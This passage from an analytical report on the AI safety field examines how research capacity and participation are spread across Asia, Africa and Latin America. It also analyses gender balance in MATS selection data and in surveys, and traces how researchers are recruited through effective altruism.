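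According to a record from the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said the first eight projects covered bias, ethical frameworks, privacy, auditing, governance testing, synthetic data, explainability, and making a model forget part of its training data. The last two overlap with technical safety research in the Bay Area, while bias, ethics and privacy are closer to AI ethics. This helps explain why India ranks so much higher in the Observatory's count of articles than on McAleese's technical list.

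Universities do most of the research that is visible from abroad. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, for example, has a Centre for Responsible AI. Fellowships also offer a way into the field. Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship has recruited in India for placements of up to six months with safety organisations, including some in Berkeley.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth of the international summits that began at Bletchley Park, and focused it on development and access to AI. The main result was the voluntary New Delhi Declaration. One of the projects it supports is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools, tests and good practice. AI companies separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The shared tools could help a university group that can't afford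 to build its own, but neither the Commons nor the companies' promises fund the group's salaries.

### Did governments come before researchers?

Nearly all of the Indian and Japanese safety articles in the Observatory's count date from before either country's safety institute could have had much influence. In South Korea and Singapore, the institutes began inside existing research centres. This is evidence against describing safety institutes in Asia as government bodies with no research community behind them, as people sometimes do.

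The description fits better if "research community" means people with paid jobs at organisations devoted to preventing serious harm from advanced AI. In Japan, volunteers started before the government did. The government's institute has 31 staff, while independent groups pay for the equivalent of only 2.5 full-time staff. No comparable count exists for the other three countries, but McAleese's list suggests that India has few such jobs.

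A country's output is also a poor measure of its influence. Singapore published too few safety articles to make the Observatory's top ten, yet it had a larger share of the most-cited articles than India, which published at least two and a half times as many safety articles overall. Singaporean researchers' ties to well-known groups abroad may partly explain this.

### Do trained researchers leave?

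The best evidence on people leaving the field comes from Japan, but it is thin. Koskinen knows about a dozen people who moved there from overseas, did independent safety research for around six months, failed to find funding and left the field. Koskinen has spoken to roughly a third of the local community and guesses that the true number is two to four times as high, or 24 to 48.

That would be a serious loss for a community with about 60 independent researchers. But someone who runs a safety group and helps people look for grants is especially likely to hear from those who fail to get them, so multiplying by three may give too high a figure. Most of these people were also foreigners who left AI safety, not Japanese researchers who left Japan. Koskinen has met dozens of others who would rather work in Japan than in London or the United States if they could find a salary.

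In its report on its first year, AI Safety Tokyo counted at least four mid-career people who had become highly engaged. One was working with the AI Alignment Network, one was considering safety research, one had helped to teach an online safety course, and one was looking for a job on a large lab's safety team. Only the last had an obvious reason to leave Japan, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

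The claim is plausible for India, but there are no figures to test it. A fellowship that places people in Berkeley gives them contacts and possible employers there, and visa rules affect who can stay. Publication databases don't record nationality, so they can't show this effect. Fellowships could settle much of the question by publishing where their alumni lived before the programme and where they worked two and five years later.

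### Local priorities and published work

The four governments' priorities differ from those of the Bay Area, which emphasizes interpretability. Japan's draft second basic plan for AI, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, concentrates on robots and on AI for particular industries. South Korea wants standards that help its exporters. India wants systems that work fairly across its languages and communities, and Singapore wants reliable tests that companies and governments elsewhere will accept.

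The public bodies' work reflects these differences. J-AISI publishes guides for companies, ETRI has its testing standard, and India's first projects lean towards fairness and auditing. The institutes also work on problems that English-speaking labs tend to neglect. For example, they jointly test models in several languages. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are on J-AISI's list of the ten members of the international network of institutes, but India is not.

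Independent researchers follow the English-speaking field more closely. The 2024 conference in Tokyo had sessions on interpretability, the oversight of very capable models and the theory of intelligent agents, all topics that would suit a conference in Berkeley. Many of the speakers came from Britain or the United States. The AI Alignment Network is an exception. In January 2026 it opened a branch devoted to "intelligence symbiosis", the idea that humans and AIs should flourish together and protect each other's well-being. Most Bay Area organisations start from the problem of keeping AI under human control.

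The question remains open for university papers. A proper test would compare the topics of papers from each country and separate papers written mainly in Asia from those with one Asian co-author on a Californian project.

Government priorities may also move closer to those of Britain and the Bay Area. Japan's roadmap for J-AISI includes tests of whether models can help make chemical or biological weapons, as well as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute will need many more technical staff to run these tests.

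## Africa, Latin America and other parts of the Global South

Organised AI safety work in Africa is only a few years old, and the groups doing it are small and funded mostly by short-term grants. The two with a record long enough to follow are the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which concentrates on governance, and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, which leans towards technical research. Latin America also has small groups, but their staff, funding and results are harder to document. The Latin Americans in the field's international records are mostly university professors.

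### ILINA in Nairobi

The ILINA Program recruits undergraduates and recent graduates from across Africa. It had already run for two years when it advertised its 2024 round. Students took a 12-week seminar, in person in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates could then spend about three months on a research project, for at least 20 hours a week. They had a mentor and were paid $3,500.

The pay may have risen a good deal since then. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a 2026 appeal on the donation website Manifund, ILINA sought $12,000 per fellow, plus travel money, to bring its stipends into line with those of other AI risk fellowships. A reviewer for the site approved the request.

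ILINA's fellowship has narrowed its focus to AI. In 2024, fellows could also choose animal welfare or pandemics. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* listed topics including how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk from AI, and what those governments could do to influence its development. The current list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, has seven areas. Three concern Africa or the Global South, including one on harms from frontier AI that are particular to these countries. The other four, which include whistleblower protection and the law on AI agents, would be equally suitable for a governance researcher in Oxford or Washington.

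Its members publish mainly on law and policy. The coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who trained as a lawyer in Nairobi and at Harvard and has worked on who should be liable for harm caused by very capable AI (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) urged the new Africa AI Council, initiated by an alliance of 40 African countries, to create a permanent AI safety task force.

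Some alumni have gone on to GovAI's research fellowship and the AI Futures Fellowship. ILINA doesn't say how many, and a second fellowship is also a temporary post. At least one member has found work in Africa. Gathoni Ireri, who studies how to stop AI from manipulating people, is a junior scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

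### Cape Town

South Africa's safety community grew partly out of student effective altruism. In 2023 Effective Altruism UCT, a group at the University of Cape Town, organised *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*. One of the speakers, Benjamin Sturgeon, was then an independent researcher and later became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa.

The organisation has hosted two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, its 2025 appeal to donors on Manifund. Its founder, Leo Hyams, led a team that completed four paid assignments for Britain's AI Security Institute, and was lead author of a NeurIPS workshop paper on predicting how models will perform on long tasks. The appeal also credits Hyams with helping at least ten people move into AI safety, including a MATS fellow,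 a software engineer at BlueDot Impact in London, and people who published papers at two large AI conferences. These claims come from the organisation's own fundraising, and some of the ten might have changed careers anyway.

Its largest documented project is a three-month fellowship in cooperative AI that ended in April 2026. Cooperative AI deals with how AI systems behave towards each other and how they might help people cooperate. About 1 applicant in 100 got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. One pair of fellows built a tool to explore whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another fellow designed a test of whether agents share private information at the right times.

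The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Six of these countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from Africa. The programme therefore did more to bring an international group to Cape Town than to train African researchers. The organisers intended this, because they want the city to become a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs, open to people who can't get visas for those countries.

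The University of Cape Town has a broader project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security, which it launched with the Global Center on AI Governance in September 2025 (UCT News, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The hub plans AI safety courses for honours students, who in South Africa are in the year after a bachelor's degree, including a technical course in the mathematics department (University of Cape Town, *About the Hub*). Its research topics include gender-based violence and disinformation in African languages. Many people in Berkeley would classify these as AI ethics, and their definition of safety is much closer to ILINA's.

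### Newer groups and Latin American academics

Groups elsewhere in Africa have more plans than results so far. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which began in 2025, offers a free four-week online course and wants to open branches at four to six universities in its first year. It has a leadership team of six and is still raising money for that year. AI Safety Zambia, which started in 2026, tries to make frontier models misbehave and collects reports from the public about scams and deepfakes.

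In Latin America, the best-documented people are senior academics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile among the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Ludermir, Loreto Bravo from Chile and Carlos Coello Coello from Mexico among the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI. These three work on neural networks, data science and optimisation, and only Ludermir's entry mentions responsible AI. Their appointments are evidence that the region has respected AI researchers, but give little indication of how many people there work on preventing serious harm.

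### What holds these groups back

Dependence on foreign money is the best-documented constraint. When AI Safety South Africa appealed for donations, it had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation and two other AI safety funders, none of them African, supported its fellowship. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was also a partner, but the appeal describes its contribution as infrastructure and research positions.

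Foreign grants bring administrative fees and give funders influence over research topics. ILINA receives donations through BERI, an American charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, holding the money and handling the paperwork. At the Cape Town fellowship, fiscal sponsorship took 8% of the planned $20,500 per fellow, or about $1,640, which is nearly as much as the budget for research managers. The Cooperative AI Foundation set the fellowship's research direction, although donors could pay for a fellow to work on something else.

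The shortage of local jobs is nearly as clear. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had an AI safety institute, and that only 26.8% of the African states with available data showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. A state could meet that standard without employing anyone to study advanced AI.

Government plans suggest that this won't change soon, since a government that hardly mentions a risk is unlikely to hire people to study it. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and official statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, and rated them by hand. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development. Six of the 13 countries scored low on safety, while Nigeria and Morocco scored high. When governments discussed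 risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs, and paid little attention to the concentration of power or to very capable systems. The ratings are Iluobe and Selvan's own judgements, and a strategy doesn't reliably show how a government will spend its money.

Universities may offer more jobs. AI Safety South Africa reported growing demand for safety researchers at the universities of Cape Town, the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, but did not say how many posts the universities had. During the fellowship, it co-hosted a workshop at Stellenbosch with the university's Policy Innovation Lab.

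Senior mentors are also scarce. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors for the Cape Town fellows, and none of them works at an African institution. Their employers include MIT, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind. Local research managers gave the fellows day-to-day guidance, but a fellow who wants to continue under the same mentor will probably have to work remotely or move.

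The evidence on whether researchers lack computing power is mixed. The University of Cape Town's plans include more computing for African researchers (University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus*), and the American company Lambda donated computing to the fellowship. Yet computing made up only 2% of the fellowship's planned budget, about $410 per fellow. The fellows may have needed little because they studied how existing models interact. Or the organisers may have chosen that subject to suit a small budget, in which case the shortage affects what people study but doesn't show up in the accounts.

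Distance from the labs is the hardest constraint to measure. A Google DeepMind researcher advised fellows in Cape Town despite the distance. It probably matters more for getting a job, since employers prefer people they have met, and for testing models before release, which requires a lab's trust.

### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a useful test of how far countries outside the main hubs take part, because it drew on more than 100 experts and governments were closely involved. According to the report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to its advisory panel. The chair, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, led a team of 33 writers.

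The table groups panel members by the country or body that nominated them, and writers by the country of their institution. Three writers have no affiliation that clearly identifies a country.

| Country or region | Panel seats | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 11 |
| Britain | 1 | 11 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Rest of Europe | 8 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 |
| Latin America | 3 | 0 |
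| Rest of Asia, Middle East and Oceania | 12 | 0 |
| International bodies | 3 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 33 |

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico have six of the panel's 32 seats, but none of the writers was at an African or Latin American institution. If the writers had been spread across countries like the panel, about six would have worked in these two regions. The United States has no seat on the panel but had a third of the writers.

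The writers and the chair had full discretion over the content, while the panel "provided technical feedback only". The panel received a draft after outside specialists had reviewed earlier versions. Companies, civil society groups and the senior advisers commented on the same draft. A panel member from Kenya could point out that a chapter overlooked African evidence, but the writers would decide whether to add it.

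Many members of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report* weren't researchers. According to a British government list from July 2025, Kenya had nominated an official at its technology ministry, Nigeria an adviser to its minister, and Rwanda the head of a technology policy centre. Brazil and Chile had nominated academics. Some nominees may have changed before publication, since the July list includes an American and the final report doesn't mention the United States. Appointing officials gives governments a channel to the report without giving young researchers in their countries experience of writing one.

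The table leaves out the report's senior advisers and reviewers, some of whom have ties to these regions. One senior adviser, Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, has written about Africa's role in AI governance. Several African organisations reviewed the report, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Equiano Institute, a safety research group.

The United Nations panel shows how much the method of selection matters. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries and three are from Latin America. The United Nations considered geography when it chose the members from more than 2,600 applicants. At least four of the eight Africans work at universities in Europe or North America, so a count by institution would cut the African share by at least half. The panel also covers AI in general, including its uses in health and climate science, so it has a larger pool of candidates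 than a report on frontier risks.

### Risks without a say

Segun and colleagues argue that African countries bear risks from AI that they have little power to influence. American and Chinese companies make the systems, which can do harm wherever people use them. AI-altered audio spread false claims during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI closed accounts that had tried to use ChatGPT to sway a presidential election in Ghana. Fragile institutions and weak enforcement of data protection laws make such harm harder to contain. Foreigners also decide which dangers deserve research. At the launch of the Cape Town hub, Chinasa Okolo argued that "Western-centric approaches" dominate the field and often exclude life in the Global South (UCT News, *UCT launches African hub to lead AI safety and governance debates*, 2025). An AI developer in Ibadan, Nigeria, makes a similar complaint in *The AI safety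 conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* and points out that the field's main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bias and environmental costs are among the harms that Segun and colleagues stress most. Bengio and colleagues made the change after consulting widely, and partly to avoid duplicating the work of the United Nations panel. More African writers might therefore not have changed the decision, but they would have helped to make it.

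Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes at its launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*, though it had no institute of its own. One member is very little representation for a continent of 54 countries, but Wiaterek and colleagues went too far when they wrote in 2025 that Africa was excluded from the network's discussions.

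The main reply is that the worst risks are global. If a company loses control of a very capable model, people in Lagos and London are both in danger, and a technique that prevents this protects them both. On this view, the field should put researchers where they can do the most to make such models safe, which usually means near the labs. *Changes in Community Dynamics* defended the field's concentration in the Bay Area on similar grounds. Wiaterek and colleagues accept that the risks are universal, but they expect the effects to be worse in Africa and want African experts who can prepare for them.

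The case for working near the labs is strong for some technical work but weak for most governance research. Testing an unreleased model requires the company's permission, and even Britain's institute lost access for 17 days when the US government intervened. But researchers anywhere can study openly released models. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* describes open access as a practical way for poorer countries to take part in safety research. Legal research doesn't require access to a lab, and a study of how deepfakes affect a Kenyan election is easier to do in Kenya.

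Another objection is that poor countries should deal with electricity, health and schools first. Iluobe and Selvan take this seriously but don't think it fully explains why governments neglect AI safety. They argue that some of the harms have already arrived and that technology companies help decide what governments regard as urgent. The objection also applies only to African governments' own budgets, because a foundation that funds AI safety and turns down a group in Nairobi would rarely spend that money on a clinic instead.

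Funders who want these countries to have a say should pay for permanent jobs, because a three-month fellowship doesn't leave a government with anyone to consult two years later. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, and the Africa AI Council's task force would be a cheaper start. Adding seats to advisory panels would cost even less, but would achieve little if the new members had no technical staff to help them read the drafts.

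Funders who care only about global risks have less reason to pay for such institutions, but they could still support work in Africa. The Cape Town fellowship planned to spend $20,500 on each fellow, including housing, meals and staff. In Berkeley, an Astra fellow receives $25,200 in pay alone over the same three months. If the research is equally good, Cape Town is better value for projects that use open models. Nobody has compared the two programmes' research, and the Cape Town fellows have had only the few months since April 2026 to publish.

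## Women and men in the field

Men outnumber women in AI safety research, but estimates of the ratio vary widely. The most lopsided estimate for the whole field comes from a 2024 survey of alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that 84% of respondents were male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one.

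The two figures are consistent because 84% is men's share of everyone in the sample, while the nine-to-one ratio compares only men and women. If both are right, women are about 9% of the sample, and the remaining 7% gave another answer or none. In a sample of about 125 people, that is roughly 105 men, 12 women and 8 others.

A dozen women are too few for a precise estimate of the field's gender ratio. Even a random sample of this size would be consistent with a true ratio of anywhere from about 5 to 16 men per woman. This sample wasn't random, since AE Studio recruited respondents by posting a link to a Google form on LessWrong and promising to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. It lists $3,720 in donations, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 respondents may not have met its criteria. Berg and colleagues included all 125 in their analysis and found that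 stricter criteria didn't significantly change their main results.

The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. But most were under 30, and nearly all had come to the survey through a single website.

In MATS's winter 2023–24 round, held during the same period, men outnumbered women 12 to 1 among mentors, 4.6 to 1 among applicants and 4 to 1 among fellows. AE Studio's figure lies between those for mentors and fellows, which makes sense because its sample mixed senior researchers with newcomers. Among its respondents with less than six months' experience, the ratio seems to have been closer to 5 to 1, though that group can have included only a few women.

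By summer 2024 the ratio of men to women among MATS applicants had fallen to 2.6 to 1, or 28% women. The supply of female graduates can't have changed that much in half a year. MATS may have reached different people, or different people may have answered the question about gender.

### Who applies to MATS and who gets in

Application records can show whether women don't apply or apply and are rejected. MATS (2026) examined its own selection process in an analysis dated 10 May 2026. Its demographics section, *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, covers the four cohorts from 7.0 to 10.0, the last of which ran in summer 2026.

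In the table, "passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have moved each rate. The last row combines the four cohorts.

| Cohort | Applicants who stated a gender | Women's share | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 126: 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 31 of 377: 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) |
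| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 228: 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 42 of 597: 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 205: 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 45 of 484: 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 430: 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 76 of 918: 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) |
| All four | 3,435 | 29% | 77 of 989: 7.8% (6.3–9.6%) | 194 of 2,376: 8.2% (7.1–9.3%) |

The totals include 70 non-binary applicants, of whom seven passed, too few to compare with the other groups. In cohort 9.0, for example, the interval for non-binary applicants runs from 5% to 48%.

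Women's share of MATS applicants rose with every cohort. Cohort 10.0 attracted 3.4 times as many women as cohort 7.0 and 2.4 times as many men. The rise of seven percentage points is unlikely to be chance in groups this large, though MATS can't tell whether its own efforts caused it.

Women and men who applied passed selection at nearly the same rate. Women had the higher rate in cohorts 7.0 and 9.0, and men had the higher rate in 8.0 and 10.0. The intervals overlap in all four cohorts. In cohort 8.0, where women did worst, the gap would have closed if four more women had passed.

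Over the four cohorts, 194 men and 77 women passed selection, a difference of 117. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about 81 would have passed. In this programme, at least, women's lower pass rate therefore explains about four of the 117, and the rest comes from the much larger number of men who applied.

### What the equal rates leave open

Gender is missing for about two-fifths of the applicants. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 5,838 completed applications for the four cohorts, compared with the 3,435 in the table. The missing share is 38% in cohort 10.0 and between 41% and 46% in the other three. Cohort 10.0 had 430 known women, but women could have made up anywhere from 19% of all its applicants, if no woman skipped the question, to 57%, if only women skipped it. Neither extreme is plausible, but a change in who answers could account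 for part of the apparent rise.

The missing answers also make the selection rates less certain. Mentors ranked 189 applicants to cohort 10.0 as people they would take, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and 126 of these received offers. The gender table includes only 107 applicants who met the mentors' standard in that cohort. If meeting the standard means being ranked, as seems likely, 82 applicants who met it have no known gender, nearly three times the number of women known to have met it.

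The measure of success also changed. MATS recorded whether applicants to cohorts 9.0 and 10.0 met the mentors' standard, but had to use a proxy for 7.0 and 8.0. This probably matters less, because the conclusion holds in the two later cohorts alone, where 8.0% of women and 8.6% of men passed.

Even with complete records, the numbers would be too small to rule out a real difference. Allowing for chance, women's pooled rate could be anywhere from about a quarter lower than men's to almost a quarter higher.

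Equal acceptance rates also don't prove equal treatment. If women who doubt their chances tend not to apply, the women who do apply may be better qualified on average than the men. A fair process would then accept a larger share of the women, and equal rates would suggest bias against them. If outreach instead attracted many women with little research experience, equal rates could mean that assessors favoured women. Comparing men and women with similar records would help distinguish these cases. Comparing the later performance of the men and women who were accepted would also help, although the mentors who rate them could also be biased.

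Women who apply to MATS tend to be more interested in governance than men are. In cohort 10.0, mentors ranked 6.7% of the people who had selected the policy and strategy track, compared with 8.7% for the empirical track and 10.9% for the theory track. Mentors could therefore rank a smaller share of women than of men overall, even if they treated both alike within every track.

### Partly blinded review

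Blinded review hides details such as an applicant's name from the assessor, so that those details can't affect the score. If assessors had been marking women down, blinding should raise women's selection rate.

MATS moved towards such a system in stages. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, each research stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared project) reviewed its own applicants, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* Cohort 9.0 added some central review, and cohort 10.0 used a fully centralised, partly blinded process. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications against set criteria, and 804 people reached the last stage, where the streams made their own choices.

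MATS found no dramatic change in outcomes for men and women after the reform. In the three cohorts before it, 8.4% of women and 8.1% of men passed. Afterwards, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men did. Women did slightly worse relative to men, but chance could easily produce a shift of this size. MATS would need about 4,700 female applicants, or eleven rounds as large as cohort 10.0, to reliably detect a gap as small as the one in that cohort.

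The result is only weak evidence that MATS's assessors had little bias to remove. MATS introduced central review, scoring by language models and blinding together or in quick succession, so a benefit from one could have cancelled out harm from another. The streams also still made the final decision. Both language models and human assessors may be able to infer gender from a women's college or a student society, even without a name.

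Blinding also can't remove the effect of earlier career disadvantages on how well applicants meet the selection criteria. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped an application more than any other kind of reference. On the empirical track, research on a distant subject counted for 60% as much as research directly relevant to the chosen streams. If women have had fewer chances to work in safety, both criteria will count against them even when the assessor doesn't know anyone's gender. Such criteria are still reasonable, since someone who has done similar research will probably need less help.

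The programming test, CodeSignal, is harder to defend. In three cohorts, applicants' scores predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. If women score lower on it than men, the test keeps some women out with no clear benefit. The evidence on ratings is limited because only people who got in have them, and a test often predicts less among the people it helped to select, since most of them did well on it. Even so, MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

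### Staff at labs and institutes

Frontier labs and safety institutes don't appear to publish the gender of their safety staff. The closest substitute is LinkedIn's data on AI jobs in general. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reported that women made up 26% of people hired for AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of those hired for other work. They made up 18% of new "members of technical staff", a title AI labs often give to researchers and engineers. The median advertised pay for that role is $223,000, compared with $51,000 for data annotators, who were split about evenly between men and women.

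Women made up 31% of the latest MATS applicants, slightly more than their share of new recruits to AI jobs in America, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The respondents to AE Studio's survey and the MATS mentors of 2023–24 were much more male. Their figures are closer to those that the AI Now Institute published in 2019, when women were 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, according to ITPro's *AI Industry "overwhelmingly" white and male*. Many of the mentors probably began their careers when women were a similarly small share of AI researchers.

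The gender figures that Britain requires large employers to publish are of little use for studying AI safety researchers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, so DeepMind has no staff of its own to report on. Google reported a median hourly pay gap of 11% between men and women in Britain in its latest figures, down from 12%, but these cover far more than safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI each have about 200 employees in London and will have to report once they have 250 in Britain, but their figures will combine safety researchers with all other staff.

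The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Women held 51.8% of the department's 2,319 posts in March 2025, according to DSIT's *gender pay gap report, 2025* (2025). That figure is of little use for estimating the share of women at the institute, which would make up less than a tenth of the department even at its 2026 size of 200. If only a quarter of those 200 people were women, the department would still reach 51.8% with women in about 54% of its other posts.

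DSIT has also changed how it recruits. It removed jargon from job adverts, put both men and women on interview panels, and tried giving candidates the questions in advance. The department says that women's success rates have since risen and credits these measures. It made several changes at once and gives no rates, so the claim is hard to assess. The changes may also have had little effect on the institute's most specialised posts, some of which it has filled without open competition.

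### Supply and recruitment

The supply of graduates could explain much of the imbalance among newcomers. Men make up roughly 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. A programme that recruited evenly from these fields would be 20% to 40% women. Women were 31% of MATS's latest applicants, a figure that needs no explanation specific to AI safety. The supply of graduates explains much less well why 92% of mentors were men, or why women's share of applicants rose by ten percentage points in half a year.

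Recruitment routes may explain some of the difference. The Effective Altruism Survey found about two men for every woman, close to the 2.1 to 1 among applicants to the latest MATS cohort. AE Studio, which recruited through LessWrong, found nine men for every woman. The samples also differ in date and seniority, so recruitment through LessWrong can't explain the whole gap. But an organisation that advertises mainly on LessWrong should probably expect fewer women to apply than one that also recruits through universities and fellowships.

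Personal contacts may affect the gender balance more than adverts do. Small safety organisations prefer to hire people they already know, and MATS applicants benefit from a reference from inside the field. If the senior people are nearly all men and mostly know other men, the imbalance can persist even if no one rejects a woman because of her gender. MATS could test this by comparing the shares of its male and female applicants who have such a reference.

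### Working climate

Women may also stay away because of how they expect to be treated. University of Tennessee research, described in the trade publication HR Dive, found that women are less likely to apply to companies where men far outnumber them, because they worry that colleagues will single them out, marginalise them or mistreat them. A company that starts with nine men and one woman can therefore find it harder to recruit women as it grows, even if nobody there behaves badly. Safety organisations are especially exposed because so many have five people or fewer. The steady rise in female applicants to MATS suggests the effect is not strong enough to stop the field from changing.

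The best-known accounts of misconduct concern effective altruism as a whole. In 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected with the movement had described experiences ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. A board member of the charity that then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, resigned after acknowledging being the subject of one account. The charity hired a law firm to examine how its staff had handled the matter.

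Seven accounts can't show whether such behaviour is more common in effective altruism than in other movements or workplaces, and they are even weaker evidence about safety organisations specifically. But the close personal ties between funders, employers and researchers in Berkeley could make complaining unusually risky. Someone who reports a colleague there may be reporting a friend of the people who decide on her next grant or job. ITPro reported that, in AI more widely, the AI Now Institute found women were often penalised for speaking out about diversity.

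Nobody knows how many women have avoided or left safety research for such reasons. The people who could answer are mostly outside the field, so surveys posted on its forums won't reach them.

### Seniority and attrition

Women are scarcer in senior posts than in junior ones. At MATS in 2023–24, women were 20% of the fellows and 8% of the mentors. LinkedIn's data on the wider AI industry show a smaller drop. From these data, the journalist Josie Cox reports that women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that they hold 20% of "head of AI" roles. LinkedIn suggests that a "leadership penalty" may keep women out of top jobs.

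Part of the difference arises because people take years to become mentors. A field might recruit 100 people, 10 of them women, and five years later another 100, 30 of them women. If nobody leaves and only people with five years' experience become mentors, 10% of the mentors and 30% of the newcomers will be women. This gap would appear even if the field promoted everyone fairly, and it would close by itself as the newcomers gained experience.

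If women leave more often or are passed over for promotion, the gap will persist. Researchers can't distinguish this from a delay in women reaching senior jobs by looking at a snapshot of job titles, because both produce the same shortage of senior women. They would have to follow the same people for several years. MATS has surveyed its alumni, but it warns that those who reply tend to be more engaged and successful, so women who have given up on the field are likely to be missing. A better approach would be to look up everyone from cohort 7.0, whether or not they answer surveys, and compare how many of the 14 women and 31 men who passed still work in safety. One cohort is too small to settle the question, but the four cohorts together include 77 women and 194 men.

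## Recruitment through effective altruism, and the field's race, age, education and class

Many AI safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism or the rationalist community, often as students. Both communities run groups, courses and events that introduce people to the subject and help them change careers. If these communities attract a narrow range of people, the safety field may end up with the same narrow range.

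### From a student group to a job

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) imagine a computer science undergraduate at an American research university. The student joins a group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on the risks. After graduating, the student works at a language model company and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Ahmed and colleagues think many real people have taken a similar path.

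Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS, organised an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, while working on a doctorate in physics. According to the podcast BlueDot Stories, discovering the movement during those years changed Kidd's career.

In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8% from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. In the 2014 survey, 39.1% had first heard of it through LessWrong, but that share has since fallen below 10%. These figures cover the whole movement, not only its members in AI safety.

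A reading course usually comes next. For its winter 2023–24 round, MATS told applicants that the ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had finished AI Safety Fundamentals' alignment course. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, it also wanted postgraduate-level research experience and a desire to reduce catastrophic risk, but encouraged people without these qualifications to apply.

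Conferences introduce newcomers to people who already work in the field. About a quarter of the most engaged respondents to the 2024 survey said that EA Global, the movement's main conference, had been important in getting them involved, compared with 3% of the less engaged. The conference may have made people more committed, or people who were already committed may have been more willing to travel to it.

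A fellowship such as MATS then gives the newcomer a mentor and a first research project. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reports that MATS aimed some of its 2023 advertising at AI safety student groups. MATS says its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Its mentors included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which might later hire the fellows.

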